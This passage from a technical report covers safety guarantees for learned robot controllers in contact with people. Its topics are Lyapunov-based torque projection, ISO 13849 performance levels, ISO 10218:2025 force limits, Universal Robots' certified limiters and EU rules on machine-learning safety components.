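A recent design uses the same condition in both stages. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, start with a conventional arm controller and train a policy to add small torque corrections. They also train a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which is zero when the arm is at its target state and positive everywhere else. If

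$$\dot V \le -\alpha V$$

always holds, $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, so the arm settles at its target.

During training, a Lagrange multiplier penalises the average violation of this condition. At run time, a projection enforces the condition at every step. Because torque affects $\dot V$ linearly, the condition has the form $b^\top\tau \le c$, and a formula replaces the quadratic program:

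$$\tau^* = \tau_{\text{raw}} - \frac{\max(0,\; b^\top\tau_{\text{raw}} - c)}{\|b\|^2}\, b.$$

If $b = (2, 1)$, $c = 20$ and the policy outputs torques of 10 and 5 N·m, then $b^\top\tau_{\text{raw}}$ is 25, which is 5 too high. The formula reduces the torques to 8 and 4 N·m, which brings the value down to exactly 20.

Using both makes sense because the training penalty teaches the policy to need few corrections, and the projection handles those that remain. Cirrincione and Fagiolini report that tracking error in their tests on a two-joint arm fell by 41% with ordinary friction and 24% with stronger friction, and that the learned function accounts for most of this improvement.

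The guarantee has two weaknesses. In some states $b$ is zero and no torque can affect $\dot V$, so the condition holds only if $V$ already falls quickly enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini state this as a requirement of their proof and propose checking it empirically. The formula also doesn't account for motor limits. If $b$ is 100 times smaller in the example and the condition is still missed by 5, the correction grows to 200 and 100 N·m, far more than most arms used near people can deliver.

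For contact with people, the choice of condition is a bigger problem. This Lyapunov function certifies that the arm reaches its target, but it doesn't limit how hard the arm presses. If a trapped hand holds the arm 5 cm short of its target, $V$ stops falling, and the filter can increase the torque towards the hand. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict between following a position and limiting a force. It adds that the equations of motion change abruptly when contact begins, so a single smooth certificate often stops being valid. Using this design for a handover would require a different certificate for the contact phase that also limits the force on the hand.

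## What do safety standards and the law accept as a guarantee?

A proof that a filter keeps the force below 140 N assumes that the force sensor reads correctly and the computer keeps running. Sensors and computers can fail, so machinery standards also limit how often the equipment that enforces a force limit may break down. The field that deals with such failures is called functional safety.

### Performance levels

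A safety function is something a machine does to reduce a risk, such as stopping an arm when the contact force gets too high. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must now specify what triggers each function, how the machine has to react and which performance level the function needs.

The performance level grades a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. For example, if a force sensor sticks at 20 N, the arm may keep pressing. A broken wire that stops the arm unnecessarily is inconvenient but not dangerous. The table gives the ranges from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, with the upper end of each range converted into years of continuous operation.

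| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to failure, at least |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Testing alone could hardly establish level d. By the $3/n$ rule, a test would have to run for three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the level from the architecture, the expected lifetimes of the components, and the share of faults that diagnostics detect.

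Suppose a single channel (one sensor, one processor and one switch) fails dangerously once in 100 years on average. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which falls in level c. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives level c as the maximum for category 1, a single channel without diagnostics. Level d requires a design that also detects its own faults. In category 2 the system tests its channel at intervals, and in category 3 no single fault may disable the function, which usually means two channels that check each other.

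### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N. It must meet these limits by design, without relying on safety functions. Any safety functions it has need only meet performance level b, or level 1 on the parallel safety integrity level (SIL) scale.

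All other robots are Class II. Ferraro and colleagues explain that safety functions on these robots can still meet the old standard's requirement of level d with a category 3 architecture, or SIL 2 with tolerance for one fault. The revised standard also accepts level d or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so manufacturers can now use a category 2 architecture.

These requirements apply to both force and speed limiting if the robot relies on them for safety. DGUV says a robot working under power and force limiting normally needs safe monitoring of speed as well as force or torque, because the robot takes time to react and stop. For complete robot applications, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d as the default for protective stops and reduced speed, and level c for the emergency stop. A designer can choose a different level after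 a more comprehensive risk assessment.

The 50 N limit for Class I comes from the Mainz study, in which that force was below the onset of pain everywhere on the body. Over 0.5 cm², the smallest contact area the test allows, 50 N corresponds to 100 N/cm². This is above the 60 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for a semi-sharp squeeze of the palm.

The test measures clamping force, which Ferraro and colleagues interpret as sustained pressing because the standard doesn't clearly define the term. If they are right, the limit doesn't cover the initial impact. A robot with 10 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 5 kg under the standard's rough rule, and at 250 mm/s the spring model predicts a peak force of about 153 N on a clamped hand. The company that integrates the robot into a workplace therefore still has to assess the risk of contact.

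The revised standard is stricter about reliability than about the force limits themselves. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning that it contains requirements. The annex with the contact limits is informative, as is the one on validating power and force limiting. (IBF Solutions describes the performance annex as informative too, which seems to be a mistake.)

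The European Union listed both parts of the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows them, authorities now presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

### A force limiter in a commercial robot

Robots from Universal Robots, such as the UR10e in the collision tests, have a certified force limit. The company's *Safety Functions Table* rates each of their safety functions at level d, category 3, with fewer than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

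The user sets a maximum force for the tool and the elbow. The safety function continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply in the current posture without exceeding that force, and the joints keep their torque within that limit. If the robot exceeds a limit or the safety system detects a fault in itself, the robot stops and cuts power to its motors, either immediately or after braking.

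Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes the force limit as a limit for clamping. The robots have separate limits on speed and momentum for impacts. The manual gives a tolerance for each limit, and the designer should assume that the actual value could exceed the setting by that much.

- The force tolerance is 25 N, so keeping sustained pressing below 140 N requires a setting of 115 N.
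- The speed tolerance is 50 mm/s. To keep the 4 kg arm from the earlier examples below 0.26 m/s, its limit for a clamped hand, the setting should be about 0.21 m/s.
- The momentum tolerance is 3 kg·m/s. This is more than the entire momentum of the same arm at 0.5 m/s, so the momentum limit is too coarse to protect a clamped hand from such a light arm.

The safety function also doesn't guarantee that a trapped hand comes free, because it is certified only to stop the arm. After a force-limit stop, the robot backs off to where it was before the force became too high, but according to the manual, the ordinary controller makes this move, outside the safety function. This move may be the bounce that Svarny and colleagues observed on the UR10e.

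Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the robot's safety system does not protect the gripper, so the gripper needs separate attention. In a handover, the arm's force limit would not stop the gripper from closing too hard on a finger.

When a safety function includes equipment outside the robot, the failure rates add up. Suppose a camera triggers the stop and has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Adding the robot's 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the complete function reaches only level c.

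### Measuring the contact force

A performance level describes how reliably a robot enforces a speed or torque limit. Someone still has to check that the limit keeps the force on a person low enough. ISO (2023) published methods for this check in ISO/PAS 5672, which covers professional robots in industry and services. The methods use a calibrated device with force and pressure sensors in place of a human body part.

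To test for pinching and crushing, the robot presses on the measuring device at a point where a person could get trapped. For impacts in which the person can move away, the tester can either mount the device so that it moves when struck, as Svarny and colleagues did with their sliding carriage, or fix it in place and convert the result.

The spring model illustrates how such a conversion can work. For the same impact speed, it gives

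$$\frac{F_{\text{free}}}{F_{\text{clamped}}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_R + m_H}}.$$

For a 4 kg arm and a 0.6 kg hand, the force on a free hand is 0.36 times the force measured on the fixed device, so a reading of 274 N corresponds to about 99 N on the hand.

ISO leaves it to others to identify hazardous contacts, so a test's result depends on where and how the tester measures. A tester can measure the worst of the few motions a programmed robot repeats, but a learned policy is harder to test because it may approach each hand differently. The practical solution is to measure at the highest speed and force the limiter permits, in the postures that produce the hardest contact, regardless of how the policy usually behaves.

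### Violations per hour and failures per hour

In simulation, Mulkana and colleagues' final policy exceeded its 50 N limit in 0.2% of handovers. At 60 handovers an hour, that would be about one violation every eight hours. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The policy's figure is at least 120,000 times higher, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.12 is the rate of contacts above the force limit when all the equipment works as designed. Level d limits how often the protective function may fail, and such a failure can hurt someone only if the robot then does something the function should have prevented.

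Suppose a limiter keeps every contact within the force limit while it works and fails dangerously once in a million hours. The policy it limits attempts 0.12 excessive contacts an hour, so after the limiter fails, the next excessive contact comes about eight hours later on average. If the operator notices that contact and shuts the robot down, people experience about one excessive contact in a million hours, compared with 120,000 without the limiter.

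That result holds only if a working limiter always keeps the force low enough, and a performance level does not establish that. If the 0.30 J energy cap from the same handover study were built to performance level e, it would be extremely reliable but would still allow about 212 N on a clamped hand.

A proof about a barrier filter has the opposite weakness. It can show that the filter's commands keep the force below the limit, but it doesn't cover the sensor the filter reads or the computer it runs on. If the sensor reads 50 N too low, the filter can hold the reading at 140 N while the force on the hand is 190 N. If the computer freezes for 0.2 seconds while the arm moves into a trapped hand at 1 cm/s, the force rises by 150 N.

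### Machine learning in the Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation originally gave the date as 14 January, which was later corrected, according to IBF Solutions.

The regulation requires certain products to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether they meet the legal requirements. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy explains in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) that this assessment is always mandatory for products in Part A of Annex I. Manufacturers may assess products in Part B themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard.

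The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the high-risk list now includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The testing company Nemko adds that a second new category covers machinery with such systems built in, and that manufacturers can't certify either category themselves.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before it goes into service. Nemko describes the rule as applying whenever an AI system performs a safety function. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an algorithm that continuously updates. The learned force filter for dressing would fit Nemko's description if the designer relied on it to protect people. It would fit the Council's example only if it kept learning from new users.

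The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but kept the existing assessment routes, so the need for independent assessment remains. Under the original act, a machine with a high-risk AI system would have had to meet the act's requirements as well as those for machinery. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

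The amendment also clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation and performance optimisation alone do not count. A network that decides whether the contact force is acceptable would therefore perform a safety function, but a policy that only moves the gripper to a person's palm would not.

According to the Department for the Economy, a system can also count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if it belongs to a product in a category that requires third-party assessment. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

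### Missing standards

Manufacturers who want to use machine learning in a safety function have few standards to follow. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet, but the law's essential safety requirements still apply. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC TR 5469) in 2024, but it offers only guidance.

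The usual methods also fit neural networks poorly. Engineers estimate a sensor's failure rate from how often such sensors break, but a network can give a wrong answer when every component is working, and may do so every time it encounters a particular sleeve or lighting condition. Redundancy would not help if the backup were a copy of the network, because the copy would make the same mistake.

Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a humanoid robot, because the robot has to balance. A 50 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground could release about 440 J of potential energy in a fall, roughly 900 times the 0.49 J that a blunt tool is allowed to transfer to a hand. ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. It may therefore cover contact between a humanoid's arms and a factory worker, but not the robot falling on someone.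 ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively balance.

### A learned policy behind a certified limiter

For now, the most practical arrangement is for the learned policy to propose movements and a separately certified limiter to restrict speed, torque and force. The policy then doesn't need a performance level, provided it can't change the limiter's settings and the integrator has measured the contact forces at those settings. A barrier filter can run between the two on an ordinary computer. It wouldn't count as protection under the standards, but it could keep the robot from reaching the certified limits and stopping in the middle of a handover.

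The policy still has to meet some legal requirements. According to IBF Solutions, the Machinery Regulation's rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour are not restricted to safety functions. The integrator must also consider dangers the limiter doesn't cover, such as a sharp object in the gripper.

The arrangement stops working if the limiter depends on a learned component. Suppose a neural network raises the arm's speed limit when it detects nobody nearby on camera. The network is then part of the safety function, because if it missed someone, the speed limit would be too high. Universal Robots' arms can also take up to 500 ms to reach their reduced settings after an external signal. In that time, an arm moving at 1 m/s and a hand moving towards it at 1.6 m/s would close a gap of 1.3 m. Without a certified way to detect people, the designer has to keep the limiter at the setting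 that is safe when someone is within reach.
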